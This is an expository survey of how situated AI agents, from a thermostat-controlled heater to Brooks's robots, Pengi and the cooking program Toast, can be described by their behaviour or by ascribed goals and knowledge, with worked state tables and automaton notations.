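# Describing agents by their behaviour, and saying what goals and beliefs they have

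## Agents that act without stored knowledge

In artificial intelligence and the philosophy around it, an agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them. People describe agents with intentional terms such as *goal*, *belief*, *want* and *know*, which attribute to a system states that are about something. They use these terms even for very simple machines. If a heater with a thermostat keeps a room near 20 degrees, its owner will say that it "wants" 20 degrees and that it has come on because it "thinks" the room is cold. But the heater stores no sentence expressing that goal or belief. Its thermostat may be little more than a metal strip that bends as it cools and closes a switch. What, if anything, makes the owner's two statements true?

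The owner may be speaking loosely, or the statements may be shorthand for a real pattern in what the heater and the room do together. A line of work that runs from cybernetics (the study of control and feedback that took shape in the 1940s) through the robotics of the 1980s to some recent mathematics has tried to make the second answer exact. The heater has no stored goals or beliefs to inspect, so the description has to come from an observer. An observer is anyone who describes the agent and its environment from outside, such as a designer or a scientist. To *ascribe* a goal or a belief to a system is to describe it, from outside, as having one.

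This section concerns situated agents. Kaelbling (1993), in *Representation and Learning in Situated Agents*, defined one as a system that "has an ongoing interaction with a dynamic environment", and gave as examples a mobile robot, a factory controller and a program that schedules meetings. The most important part of this definition is that the interaction is ongoing. A factory controller never delivers a final answer that anyone can check against its input, as a program that sorts a list does. Its actions change what it senses next, so one can only judge it by how the factory runs over time.

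### The classical design

For about three decades, most AI researchers built agents for which the question about the heater is easy to answer. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1963) proposed a program that would hold a list of sentences in a formal language and draw conclusions from them. Some conclusions would be statements, and others would be commands that the program would carry out when it deduced them. In their 1994 survey, *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, Wooldridge and Jennings call this general type a "deliberate agent". Such an agent has an explicit symbolic model of the world and decides what to do by logical or near-logical reasoning over that model.

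The usual third part was a planner. STRIPS, the best known early planner, took a symbolic description of the world, a description of the desired state, and a list of actions, each with its preconditions and effects. It then searched for a sequence of actions that would turn the current state into the desired one. A heater built this way would store the sentence "The room is at 19 degrees" and, in a separate list of goals, "The room is at 20 degrees". The planner would select the action HEAT, which raises the temperature by one degree, write a one-step plan, and pass it to an executive, the part that carries out plans.

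This heater plainly wants 20 degrees, because that goal is written as a sentence in its list of goals. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, opposes the corresponding view of knowledge, on which a machine knows a fact if its state encodes the fact as a sentence of an interpreted formal language, or if the rules of a suitable logic derive that sentence from others it encodes. Such stored sentences, or similar structures that the agent consults or reasons with, are its explicit internal knowledge. Somebody still has to interpret the language by saying what its symbols stand for, because naming a symbol TEMPERATURE does not connect it to a room.

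By the mid-1980s the design had run into practical problems. Wooldridge and Jennings name two that were far from solved: turning the world into an accurate symbolic description, and reasoning with that description, both quickly enough for the result to be useful. Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, blamed the division of labour between planner and executive, in which "the planner is smart and the executive is dumb". Someone about to walk through the kitchen door to fetch a pen may find the door closed, or see a nearer pen on a desk just outside it. A dumb executive can deal with the closed door or use the nearer pen only if the planner foresaw it and wrote it into the plan, and there is no end to the things worth foreseeing. The executive must also work out which objects in front of it the plan's symbols refer to. That would be simple if every block carried a bar code, but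 luggage in airports and turns on highways are not labelled for this purpose.

### Brooks's robots and Pengi

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, set out an alternative in 1985 called the subsumption architecture. He built a robot's controller as a stack of layers, each of which connects sensing to acting for one job. The lowest layer might keep the robot from hitting things, and the next might make it wander. All the layers run at once. A higher layer can take over from a lower one when something triggers it, and the lower one keeps working if the higher one fails. The controller never merges its readings into a single map. Wooldridge and Jennings report that the robots did no explicit reasoning, yet performed tasks that would have been impressive in a symbolic system.

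*Intelligence without Representation*, a later history of Brooks's work, quotes a reply to critics in which he rejects traditional AI representations and explicit representations of goals inside the machine, but allows "representations which are partial models of the world". A Brooks robot therefore has no list of goals to inspect, so if it has goals at all, it must have them because of something other than a stored sentence.

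Philip Agre and David Chapman, also at MIT, presented a program that plays the video game Pengo in *Pengi* (1987). The program engages in "complex, apparently planful activity without requiring explicit models of the world". In the game, a cartoon penguin moves among ice cubes and bees. A bee can kill the penguin by stinging it or kicking a cube into it, while the penguin can kill a bee only by kicking a cube into it. The bees never stop moving and change direction at random every few seconds, so a plan to sneak behind a particular cube and kick it at a particular bee tends to be out of date before the penguin arrives.

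Pengi's central system, which makes the decisions, is a circuit of logic gates and wires with no memory. It takes signals from a visual system and outputs three bits for the joystick and the button. A conventional program would have kept a model of the board, with a name for every object that matters (BEE-34, ICE-CUBE-61), and reasoned about the likely effects of each move. Pengi has no such model, and instead of naming individual bees it uses roles such as *the-bee-I-am-attacking*. Whichever bee the penguin is currently manoeuvring against fills the role, so Pengi can use the same response for any bee.

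In one position in the game, no cube is in line with the bee, but if the penguin kicks a certain cube to the right, it will hit a second cube and stop in line. The penguin can then kick it at the bee. A planner would write this down as four steps (go to the cube's left side, kick, go to its top, kick), and the executive would have to keep checking that the plan still applied. Pengi writes nothing down and in effect works out each action afresh from the current situation, although it can take into account what may happen next.

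Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, reports that Pengi won occasionally and played a little better than he did. The program can always see the whole board, whereas most creatures see only part of their surroundings, and its makers chose the useful roles by hand. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, concedes that Pengi is specific to its game, does not improve with practice, and cannot detect certain kinds of novelty. Pengi is therefore not a general theory of intelligence, but it does show that an agent can pursue something flexibly and against opposition without storing a plan or a model of its world.

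Wooldridge and Jennings group Brooks's robots and Pengi together as "reactive" architectures, meaning ones with no central symbolic world model and no complex symbolic reasoning. Chapman rejected the label for Pengi. Pengi's visual system keeps some state, as markers on points of interest in the image, so Pengi can respond differently to identical sensor readings.

### The mechanism and the observer's description

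Agre distinguished between machinery and dynamics, and the rest of the subject relies on this distinction, often under other names. Machinery is the physical device. A dynamic is a regularity in how a certain kind of individual interacts with a certain kind of world. Agre gives the everyday example of a stack of bowls in a kitchen cupboard. Whoever uses a bowl puts it back on top, so over the months the unused bowls sink to the bottom. The sinking is real and predictable, but nobody intends it, and it depends on gravity and the shape of the bowls as much as on the person. Agre insists that a dynamic is a theorist's description and "not a structure in any agent's head". The dynamic also doesn't cause the sinking, which happens because somebody keeps putting other bowls on top of the unused ones.

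Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling applied the same distinction to design. In their approach, the designer writes sentences about the world, and a compiler turns them into a circuit that contains none of them. In an example from the survey entry *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, the designer states that it is raining whenever a certain input bit is on, that rain makes the ground wet, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. The designer then asks for an output bit that is on only if the ground is wet, and the compiler produces a very simple circuit with that property. *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling 1986) defines a machine's knowledge by the correlation between its state and the state of its environment, so a machine can know something without storing any formulas.

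Treating agents in this way requires two things. The first is a common vocabulary for the agent and its surroundings. The natural candidate is behaviour, meaning what a system does over time in response to what happens to it, whatever mechanism produces it. A room has behaviour in this sense, just as a heater does. Two descriptions of behaviour fit together directly, but if the observer describes the heater by its sentences and the room by its physics, a further theory has to join the two. The second, harder task is to define *goal* and *belief* in terms of behaviour, so that "the heater wants 20 degrees" is true or false depending on the pattern of behaviour. A heater is a good example to begin with because McCarthy, whom Wooldridge and Jennings quote, thought that ascribing mental qualities is most straightforward for machines of known structure, such as thermostats, though most useful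 for things whose structure is incompletely known.

### A heater, step by step

Kaelbling and Rosenschein, in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, model the world as two automata, one for the agent and one for its physical environment. An automaton is an abstract machine that is in one *state* at a time. Its state is everything about it at that moment that affects what it will do from then on. At each step, it receives an *input* from outside and produces an *output* that acts on the outside. A fixed *update rule* gives its next state from its present state and the input. Each of the two automata affects the other through its output.

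A simple example is a heater controller with two states, on and off. The room's state is its temperature in whole degrees, and any change in it depends only on whether the heater is running. At each step the controller first acts. When on, it heats the room by 1 degree, and when off, it idles and the room cools by 1 degree. It then senses the new temperature as one of three readings: low (19 degrees or less), mid (exactly 20) or high (21 or more). A low reading switches the controller on, a high reading switches it off, and a mid reading leaves its state unchanged.

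| Present state | Output | Next state if low | Next state if mid | Next state if high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | heat (+1) | on | on | off |
| off | idle (−1) | on | off | off |

The pair (on, 19) means the joint state in which the controller is on and the room is at 19 degrees. This state determines all later states of the controller and the room.

| Joint state | Output | New temperature | Reading | Next joint state |
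|---|---|---|---|---|
| (on, 19) | heat | 20 | mid | (on, 20) |
| (on, 20) | heat | 21 | high | (off, 21) |
| (off, 21) | idle | 20 | mid | (off, 20) |
| (off, 20) | idle | 19 | low | (on, 19) |

After four steps the pair returns to its starting state, and it repeats this cycle forever. Other starting states lead into the same cycle. From (off, 15), the controller idles once, reads low at 14 degrees, switches on, and heats until the pair reaches (on, 19). From (on, 30), it heats once more, to 31 degrees, reads high, and idles until the pair reaches (off, 21). A *history* is the complete sequence of joint states from a given start.

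The room is at 20 degrees twice in each cycle. The sensor reads mid both times, but the controller heats after one reading and idles after the other. A table from present readings to actions cannot describe this controller, for the same reason that it could not describe Pengi. Describing it takes a *policy*, which is the full rule for how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. For a controller that starts in the off state, the policy is to heat if the latest reading other than mid was low, and otherwise to idle. This policy also covers sequences that the room will never produce, such as a low reading followed directly by a high one, which would require the temperature to jump from 19 or below to 21 or above in a single step.

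A policy doesn't specify the mechanism that carries it out. A switch that stays where the last extreme reading put it would follow this policy, and so would a classical agent that stored the sentence "the last extreme reading was low", deduced from it the command to heat, and obeyed. The mechanism can also be far smaller than the policy written out as a table. The AI researcher Matthew Ginsberg objected to systems like Pengi on the grounds that a rule assigning an action to every combination of sensor readings must grow exponentially with the number of sensors. Chapman replied with Blockhead, a program that copies a stack of labelled blocks. With 45 blocks there are about 10<sup>56</sup> arrangements, so a table would be unmanageable, but Blockhead acts correctly in all of them with a central circuit of 152 gates and a visual system that tracks a handful of markers. The circuit is small because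 the task has structure. When Blockhead digs out a block, it doesn't matter which blocks are piled on top.

A *possible situation* is a joint state of agent and environment that the observer accepts as one that could occur. Kaelbling and Rosenschein hold part of the agent's state fixed and look at all the world states that can occur while that part has the same value. The result depends on which situations the observer accepts. If the controller may start in either state and at any temperature, and the observer counts the starting moment, then the on state can occur with any temperature. If the observer accepts only the cycle, the four possible situations are on at 19 degrees, on at 20, off at 20 and off at 21.

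## Choosing between a description by knowledge and one by behaviour

An observer can describe the heater in two ways. One is its owner's: it wants 20 degrees and thinks the room is cold. The other is the table of states, readings and outputs, together with the rule for how the room warms and cools. The argument for starting from behaviour, as the table does, has four premises:

1. Ordinary objects and natural laws have no knowledge. An observer who describes agents by what they know therefore needs a second vocabulary for the rest of the world, whereas everything has behaviour.
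2. What an agent achieves depends on the agent and its environment together, so a list of what it knows leaves out half of the explanation.
3. Many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so a description of an agent should not presuppose one of them.
4. People easily mistake a designer's words for a behaviour for parts of the machine.

If a "description by knowledge" is a list of sentences stored in the machine, the argument is hard to reject, because Brooks's robots and Pengi store no such sentences. A more careful description by knowledge makes no claim about what the machine stores, and is a much better test of the four premises.

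### Predicting a system from its goals and knowledge

Allen Newell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a careful account of description by knowledge in *The Knowledge Level* (1980), his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Engineers describe a computer at several levels, for example as electrical circuits, as logic, or as a program that manipulates symbols. Each level has its own components and laws, and an engineer can usually work at one level while ignoring those below it. Newell proposed a further level above the program, where the system is an agent with a body that can act, some goals and some knowledge. This level has one law, the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action.

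Newell then used this principle to define an agent's knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent so that the principle yields its behaviour. No part of the machine has to correspond to a piece of knowledge, and Newell thought that no part could. A good chess player might act on whether the queen can take a pawn now, whether it can do so next move, or whether it can if the bishop moves, and nobody can say in advance where the list of such questions ends. The player has a finite set of structures and processes that can produce the answers when they matter.

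The observer can make predictions without a theory of those processes by imagining having the agent's goals, looking at the environment they share, and working out what to do. Newell thought this a good way to predict that people will find the bedroom in their own house, but a poor way to predict whether they still remember a telephone number they have just looked up. An observer using this method also treats the agent as knowing everything that follows from what it knows, although no student sees all the consequences of a new set of axioms.

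Sometimes the principle of rationality gives no prediction. Newell's example is Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess knows that one door hides a tiger and the other a beautiful rival whom her lover would have to marry. She signals to him which door to open. An observer who knew everything about her knowledge and goals still could not predict which door she would choose. Newell called this "radical incompleteness" and accepted it as an essential feature of the knowledge level.

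The heater is a small example of the same gap. Suppose an observer says that its goal is 20 degrees and that it knows the latest reading. At 19 degrees, heating leads to the goal, and at 21 degrees, idling does, so the principle gives the right action in both cases. At 20 degrees, either action takes the room one degree away from the goal, so the principle doesn't determine which one the controller takes. The controller heats one of the two times the room reaches 20 degrees in each cycle and idles the other time. The goal and the knowledge therefore give only two of the four steps in the cycle, all of which are in the state table.

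### One vocabulary for the agent and its world

Newell acknowledged that his levels describe computer systems and not their environments. For instance, an aeroplane with an onboard computer cannot itself be described as bits moving between registers. He did not think this mattered much, because a designer needs to describe the environment only as the signals or symbols the system receives.

That isn't enough for the heater, whose actions change its own later readings. Nobody could discover the four-step cycle from the controller's side alone.

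Agre and Horswill, in *Lifeworld Analysis*, treat the environment as a state machine and the agent's behaviour as a rule that acts on it. Their example is a simulated kitchen in which the cook, the oven and the customers are all objects that perform actions. The cook prepares food, the oven transfers heat and the customers place orders.

They also point out that if an organism and its surroundings are both mechanisms that obey the same principles, the skin between them is no more interesting than any other surface, and the agent can dissolve into "one big machine". So the first premise, that behaviour covers everything, is correct, but this is also its weakness, because the observer still has to decide where the agent ends and the environment begins, and describing both in the same vocabulary doesn't settle that.

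### What the environment contributes

Agre and Horswill's kitchen mainly supports the second premise, that agent and environment produce the result together. In their formalism, an environment is a set of states and a set of actions, each of which turns any state into another or leaves it unchanged. They define "policy" more narrowly than the heater example needed, as a rule that assigns an action to each present state of the environment, regardless of earlier inputs. A goal is a set of states, and a policy solves the problem if following it eventually brings the environment into that set.

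Their main tool is *reduction*, which shows that an agent can treat a complicated environment as a simple one. Let π be a rule that turns each state s′ of the complicated environment into a state of the simple one by dropping details. It is a simple reduction if every action a in the simple environment has a counterpart a′ in the complicated one such that, for every s′,

π(a′(s′)) = a(π(s′)).

Acting and then using π to drop details gives the same result as dropping them first and then acting. If the goal depends only on details that π keeps, the agent can choose its actions as if it were in the simple environment.

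An egg goes from fresh to broken, beaten, cooked and finally burnt, and we can number these states from 1 to 5. Until the egg burns, exactly one action changes it in each state: break, beat, heat, and heat again. If π keeps only the state's number, these all become the same action, "advance by one". The policy is then to advance until the egg is cooked and leave it alone afterwards, which works from every state except burnt. The policy also requires that the cook can always leave the egg as it is. Agre and Horswill note that this is not a trivial assumption. An egg left in a hot pan, for example, goes on cooking.

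Their program, Toast, simulates a short-order cook. It divides most of the kitchen into materials and tools. Materials, such as eggs and bread, pass through a single chain of states. The cook can always return tools, such as whisks and pans, to a ready state without disturbing anything else, usually by washing them. At each clock tick, Toast chooses a material it has already started on and looks up the action that advances it. If the necessary tools are clean, it performs the action. Otherwise, it cleans a dirty one. It stores no plan and no model of the kitchen.

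In one run, Toast had to make an omelette, two pancakes and a slice of toast, set the table, and clean up. It beat the eggs and put butter in a pan. While the butter melted, it started the toaster, and while the bread toasted, it laid the table. When the toaster popped, Toast buttered the slice and went back to the omelette. Later, it added baking powder to the pancake batter, folded the omelette, and then added milk to the batter. A spectator could easily think Toast had a schedule in mind.

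Toast uses the state of the kitchen to keep track of which egg it is cooking. A cook that instead picked any uncooked egg at each step could, with an endless supply, start egg after egg and never finish one. In the original version, an unbroken egg was by convention idle, and any other egg was in use. In a later version, idle eggs stayed in the refrigerator and eggs in use stayed on the counter or in the pan, so any egg the cook found in its workspace was one it should be cooking. It could cook two eggs by alternating between two workspaces. Agre and Horswill prove that two tasks can't interfere with each other if they alter separate objects, and that a cook that keeps returning to both will finish both.

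A list of what Toast knows would contain little more than the table of next steps. The same list would be true of Toast in a kitchen where it failed, such as one where dirty whisks could never be cleaned. So the list cannot explain why Toast succeeds, and the second premise is correct about such lists. Newell partly answers this, because his observer must also look at the environment to see which actions lead to which goals. But his description has no way to include the facts that make so little knowledge sufficient: the single chains, the washable tools, and the habit of keeping idle eggs in the refrigerator.

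Toast is a simulation, and its makers designed both the kitchen and the cook. They do not claim that its design is very general, though they think many other environments have the regularities it depends on. They also say that nobody could live in a wholly reactive way, and that people often improvise. For example, someone might prise open a lid with the handle of a spoon, which is not in Toast's table of customary uses.

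### Mechanisms and the observer's words

Toast also helps in assessing the third premise. Agre and Horswill wrote many versions of it with very different control structures, and used their formalism to show what the versions had in common. Neither a policy nor Newell's principle of rationality, which connects knowledge directly to action, specifies the mechanism. The variety of mechanisms is therefore a reason not to describe agents by their stored sentences, but it is not a reason to prefer behaviour to knowledge in Newell's sense.

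To describe an agent by its knowledge, Newell's observer has to assume that the agent is rational. Newell found it unclear in what sense a system that isn't rational could have knowledge. A state table describes behaviour without that assumption, so it applies just as well to a miswired heater that switches off whenever the room is cold.

The fourth premise concerns a mistake that William Clancey, a researcher at the Institute for Research on Learning, saw throughout his field. In *The Frame of Reference Problem in Cognitive Modeling*, Clancey (1989) considered several kinds of robot and asked whether the representations belonged to the robot, its designer or an observer. A classical planner stores the designer's descriptions of the world in its memory, whereas in Rosenschein's method only the designer has them.

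Clancey's best example is AARON, a drawing program by the artist Harold Cohen that produced pictures of people standing in a garden. Viewers see depth in these pictures, with some figures behind others. AARON followed simple two-dimensional constraints, such as finding enough space for the next thing, and checked the state of the drawing as it went. It had no mental picture of the finished drawing and no rules of aesthetics. A viewer who said "AARON knows how to compose a scene in depth" would be describing what the program and the growing drawing produced together, so someone who examined only the program would not find that knowledge there.

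Clancey concluded that most existing cognitive models should count as descriptions of this kind. They belong to an observer's frame of reference and describe patterns in an agent's interaction with its environment, not mechanisms inside the agent that cause its behaviour. Newell agreed that no physical structure *is* the knowledge, so his account already guards against mistaking the description for a mechanism. He and Clancey disagree about what the description describes. Newell held that the knowledge level really exists and is more than a point of view, while Clancey thought the observer's expectations and purposes always shape what the observer sees in the behaviour.

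Clancey made the same criticism of descriptions by behaviour. He argued that Rosenschein's specifications still contain the designer's ideas about which objects and conditions exist, and that the designer may come to interpret them differently. The heater's table also reflects somebody's decisions to measure the room in whole degrees, to count everything up to 19 as low, and to ignore the furniture. A description by behaviour therefore depends on an observer no less than a description by knowledge does. It is only less likely to mislead in one way, since nobody expects the heater to contain a component called "the four-step cycle".

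### Whether the situated systems were symbolic

Some critics thought the whole contrast was mistaken. In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) argued that the systems meant to replace symbolic AI were themselves symbolic. (Herbert Simon had worked with Newell on symbolic AI since its beginnings.) They defined a symbol as a pattern that a system can compare with other patterns and that designates something, such as an object or a movement. A symbol system turns what it senses into symbols, stores and transforms them, and turns some of them into actions, with or without planning.

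Brooks's robots fit this definition. Their lowest layer converts sonar readings into a map of coordinates and sends a command to halt if something lies straight ahead. Pengi fits it too, although its designers had argued that a role such as *the-bee-I-am-attacking* was not a symbol in the traditional sense, because it did not always refer to the same object. Vera and Simon replied that, by this reasoning, the words "this" and "she" would not be symbols either.

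Vera and Simon also showed how an ordinary symbolic program could act in a situated way. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player has to move a pile of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a disk on a smaller one. A classical program breaks the task into smaller piles and keeps a stack of unfinished goals in memory. It doesn't need to check the pegs, so it fails if somebody else moves a disk. Vera and Simon's alternative looks for the largest disk that is not yet on the target peg and moves it there if it can. Otherwise, it finds the largest disk in the way and tries to move that one to the other peg, and so on until it finds a disk it can move. This program consists entirely of rules that operate on symbols, yet it has no stack of goals and no model of the puzzle, and it continues correctly after any interference.

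According to Vera and Simon, people who are new to the puzzle often use some version of this perceptual strategy, and with practice they tend to move towards planning whole piles at a time.

Their larger examples combined quick reactions with plans. Phoenix fought simulated forest fires in Yellowstone National Park. Its bulldozers retreated from the flames by reflex, within seconds, while a separate component planned on a scale of hours. Navlab was a driverless road vehicle. In one configuration, a neural network steered it along the road but could not determine when to turn left to reach a destination, so a module with a map took over for such decisions.

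In *Response to Vera and Simon*, Clancey called it a "category error" to treat brain structures as the same kind of thing as the symbols people create and use. He accepted that "symbol" can usefully cover words, smoke signals, neural maps and icons, but thought a science of symbols has to distinguish between them.

The definition is broad. Vera and Simon see every reason to regard the signals as symbols even when the link between stimulus and response is wired in. The heater's controller turns a temperature into one of three readings, remembers one bit and issues a command, so it seems to qualify. Calling a system symbolic in this sense doesn't imply that it stores a sentence about its goal. Vera and Simon are right that situated action doesn't need a new, non-symbolic kind of machine, but the argument for describing agents by their behaviour doesn't depend on such a machine, since a policy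 can describe a symbolic machine as well as any other. The two sides hold similar views on the importance of the environment. Vera and Simon agree that real situations are too rich for a robot's internal models to capture fully, and that the robot needs continual feedback to correct them.

### Tasks that need concepts

Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, raised a more serious difficulty in answer to Brooks's view that the great majority of intelligent activity (97%, in Kirsh's version) needs no symbolic representation. Kirsh thought "representation" was too unclear a word to argue about, because the signals in Brooks's robots already vary with features of the world. He asked about concepts instead. An agent with the concept *red* can recognise what red things have in common and also consider that something else, such as an apple or some paint, might be red.

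Kirsh agreed that many tasks need no concepts, and gave the example of a jigsaw puzzle. The player can find out whether a piece fits by looking and trying, and a correct placement never spoils a later one, so the player doesn't need to think ahead. Toast's kitchen is similar, because each egg has one next step and cooking one egg doesn't ruin another.

He then listed five kinds of activity that require more than following local cues. Some require predicting what other agents will do, and some require preparing for things the agent can't yet sense. Some require understanding a situation from a standpoint other than the agent's own, as when it follows a new recipe or takes advice. Others involve solving a problem, such as working out how much paper a parcel needs, or creating something, as people do whenever they talk. An ordinary task can combine these with simpler activities. Someone making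 tea for guests can pour and stir by following local cues, but first has to work out how many cups and biscuits to bring, and how to arrange them on the tray so that nothing falls off on the way to the parlour.

Kirsh made similar points about wants and failures. A simple robot might act on its strongest want, like a person who opens the refrigerator and takes whatever appeals most. That method doesn't explain why someone turns down an unpleasant breakfast in return for a voucher for a five-course lunch. When the standard repairs to a radio don't work, a good repairer reasons about what could be causing the fault. A designer could in principle build in a response to every possible fault, but would need a vast number of responses and would have to use concepts to work them out.

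*Lifeworld Analysis* gives a partial answer. Agre and Horswill think that tasks with many interacting parts are rare, and that people arrange their surroundings to keep them rare. Most kitchens, for example, have enough bowls because a cook with too few would have to schedule their use. This solves some of the tea-maker's problems, but only because someone stocked the cupboard well. It helps little with advice, which can be about anything.

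An agent that has concepts and makes plans still responds in some way to every sequence of inputs, so it has a policy. One could therefore reply that Kirsh's argument is about mechanism, but this doesn't help an observer who has to write the policy down. In one of Kirsh's examples, someone hears that a friend has broken his legs in a car accident, so she expects to see him on crutches and can recognise him from a distance. A policy for her would need to cover every piece of news she might hear, followed by every scene she might then see. Blockhead's circuit could be small because most details of the stack of blocks never mattered, but for her, which details matter depends on what she has been told. "She knows that he has broken his legs" covers an enormous number of these cases in a few words, so for agents like her, a description by knowledge is the only one an observer could use.

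### Which description to use

A description by behaviour works better for questions about an agent and its environment together, such as whether the room will stay near 20 degrees, what the factory will do if a sensor sticks, or which features of the kitchen the cook depends on. It also works better for any system that does not act rationally, including one that has broken down.

A description by knowledge is better when the agent is competent, its goals are fairly stable, and the observer can see roughly what the agent has seen. It is particularly useful in new situations, for which nobody has written out the agent's responses. Neither description helps much in predicting how long the agent will take, or when it will forget something or slip. Newell left those questions to the symbol level, which describes the mechanism. He also noticed that people mix the levels in everyday life, assuming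 that others act on what they know but sometimes forget it.

An observer who can give both descriptions has a good reason to start with behaviour. A goal of 20 degrees and knowledge of the latest reading fit the heater, but two other controllers fit that description equally well, one that always heats at 20 degrees and one that always idles there. The state table distinguishes all three. An observer who has the table can check any proposed goal or belief against it, but one who has only the goal and the knowledge can't reconstruct the table.

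## Writing agents, objects and laws in one notation

The heater's controller has a state table, but the rule for how the room warms and cools has so far been only a sentence. An observer who wants to know what the heater and the room do together has to switch between the two. Researchers have devised several notations that cover both. They differ in what they make easy to write and what they don't show. With all of them, the observer has to make some decisions about the heater and the room before writing anything.

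### Two coupled machines

The notation closest to the state table is a pair of machines, which Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) use in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. A is the set of possible actions and S is the set of possible sensor values. The agent is a *Moore machine*, which has a set of states X and two functions. The readout function r: X → A gives the agent's action in each state, and the update function u: X × S → X gives its next state from its present state and what it senses. The environment is a *Mealy machine*, which has a set of states Y and one function, e: Y × A → Y × S. This function takes the environment's present state and the agent's action, and gives the environment's next state and the value that reaches the agent's sensors.

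Coupling the two produces a system whose state is a pair (x, y) and whose update map is

h(x, y) = (u(x, s), y′), where (y′, s) = e(y, r(x)).

For the heater, X contains the states on and off, and Y contains the temperatures in whole degrees. The readout function is r(on) = heat and r(off) = idle, and u is the part of the state table that gives the next state after each reading. The room's function is

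e(T, heat) = (T + 1, reading of T + 1)

e(T, idle) = (T − 1, reading of T − 1).

At (off, 20), the controller idles and e gives 19 degrees and a low reading, which u uses to turn the controller on. So h(off, 20) = (on, 19), which is the last step of the four-step cycle.

This notation is convenient for calculating what happens next and for proving that something will always hold. Virgo and colleagues use it to prove a theorem about agents that keep their surroundings, or themselves, in good order. It is less convenient for showing laws. In this example, the law of cooling is that the room loses 1 degree per step when nothing heats it. The second line above combines this law with a fact about the thermometer, and an observer with ten rooms would have to write the law ten times.

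Virgo and colleagues make the agent a Moore machine and the environment a Mealy machine so that the agent's action, the environment's reaction and the new sensor value all fit into one time step. They point out that swapping the two machines would change the results only slightly, so the kind of machine doesn't separate agents from environments.

### Many automata and the word "can"

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, described the world as any number of automata connected by signal lines. Each person in a room might be one automaton, and the rest of the room one or more others. Each signal depends only on the present state of the automaton that sends it. If c is the controller's state, T the temperature, a the signal to the room and s the signal back, the heater and the room become

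c(t + 1) = U(c(t), s(t)), where s(t) is the reading of T(t)

T(t + 1) = T(t) + 1 if a(t) is heat, and T(t) − 1 if a(t) is idle.

Here U is the controller's update rule, and a(t) is heat when c(t) is on.

McCarthy used this to give "can" an exact sense. A program that decides what to do by reasoning has to compare several actions it *can* take, although it is deterministic and will take only one of them. McCarthy and Hayes imagined disconnecting an automaton's output lines and replacing them with inputs that somebody outside the system may set freely. The automaton can bring about a condition if some sequence of signals on these inputs eventually puts the system into a state where the condition holds, regardless of what the automaton would actually have sent. From (on, 19), the controller never lets the room get above 21 degrees, but eleven heat signals in a row would take it to 30, so the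 controller can bring it to 30.

The same operation defines one sense of "cause". An automaton caused a condition if changing the automaton's output would have prevented the condition. If the room went from 19 to 20 degrees, the controller caused the rise, because the room would have gone to 18 if the controller had idled.

What an automaton can do therefore depends on its place in the network, not on what is inside it. Any other device with the same connections, even one that always idles, can also bring the room to 30 degrees. McCarthy and Hayes admitted that this is counter-intuitive for people, and they didn't look for a single best notion of "can", since everyday speech uses several.

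They also acknowledged the limits of the notation. They called a representation *metaphysically adequate* if the world could have that form without contradicting the facts of interest, and *epistemologically adequate* if a person or machine can use it in practice to express the facts they have. For example, physicists explain the properties of a gas by treating it as a great many moving particles, but nobody ever determines the position of even one molecule. In practice, people know things like the gas's pressure and temperature.

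Interacting automata are adequate in the first sense only. Representing what someone knows might take 2 to the power of 10<sup>10</sup> states, and nobody knows another person well enough to list them. The notation also has no natural way to express "John is at home". Because someone in a room may pick up any object in it, the representation would need a signal line from the person to every object. McCarthy and Hayes therefore used automata to define concepts and developed a different, logical language for stating facts. An automaton is a practical description of only a few agents, such as a heater with two states.

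### Private state, rules and ABLE

An observer usually sees only part of what goes on, and Nigel Seel built this into the notation of *The Logical Omniscience of Reactive Systems* (1991). The agent and everything around it are deterministic automaton-objects. A *scene* is a collection of these objects, each in a definite state. All the objects update together to produce the next scene, and the endless sequence of scenes is a history. Each object has a public state and a private one. Its next state can depend on its own private state and the public states of the others, but the observer sees only the public states.

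Rules then restrict the public states. They all have the form "if such and such has happened, this will follow", whether they concern the agent or its environment. For the heater, with the temperature and the flow of heat as public states and the switch as a private one, they might be:

- If heat is flowing, the next temperature is 1 degree higher, and otherwise it is 1 degree lower.
- If the latest temperature other than 20 was below 20, heat flows, and if it was above 20, no heat flows.

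The first rule describes the room and includes the law of cooling. The second rule is the heater's policy, written as a condition on past temperatures. It applies once the heater has taken a reading other than mid. Like any policy, it leaves out the mechanism, which here is the switch.

The observer uses the rules to narrow down the possible histories. Suppose someone knows how the room behaves but not what a new heater does at 20 degrees. When the room first reaches 20 degrees with the heater running, the heater might keep running or stop, and histories of both kinds fit everything seen so far. The next scene rules out one kind. Seel based an account of what an agent knows on these shrinking sets of histories. *The Intentional Description of Reactive Systems* (Seel, 2010) describes both robots and their environments as automata, and treats sentences about knowledge or wants as logical formulas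 that are true or false of those automata.

Rules like these can also be a programming language. Peter Wavish, David Connah and others at Philips's research laboratories in the UK developed ABLE, the Agent Behaviour Language. According to the survey entry *Connah and Wavish* (1994), an ABLE programmer writes simple, rule-like "licences", which loosely resemble the layers of Brooks's robots and may include some representation of time. A compiler turns them into a simple digital machine, written in C. The result runs very fast, and Philips reportedly used it to control an application on Compact Disc-Interactive, a multimedia format.

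The method resembles Rosenschein and Kaelbling's, in which a compiler also turns a designer's sentences into a circuit, but *Connah and Wavish* notes that ABLE appears to have no equivalent theory behind it. ABLE's makers also had systems of many agents in mind. The programme in Steiner and Müller (1991), *MAAMAW'91 Pre-Proceedings of the 3rd European Workshop*, lists a talk by Wavish on exploiting emergent behaviour in them, and Wavish and Graham (1994), in *Roles, Skills and Behaviour*, took a situated-action approach to organising them.

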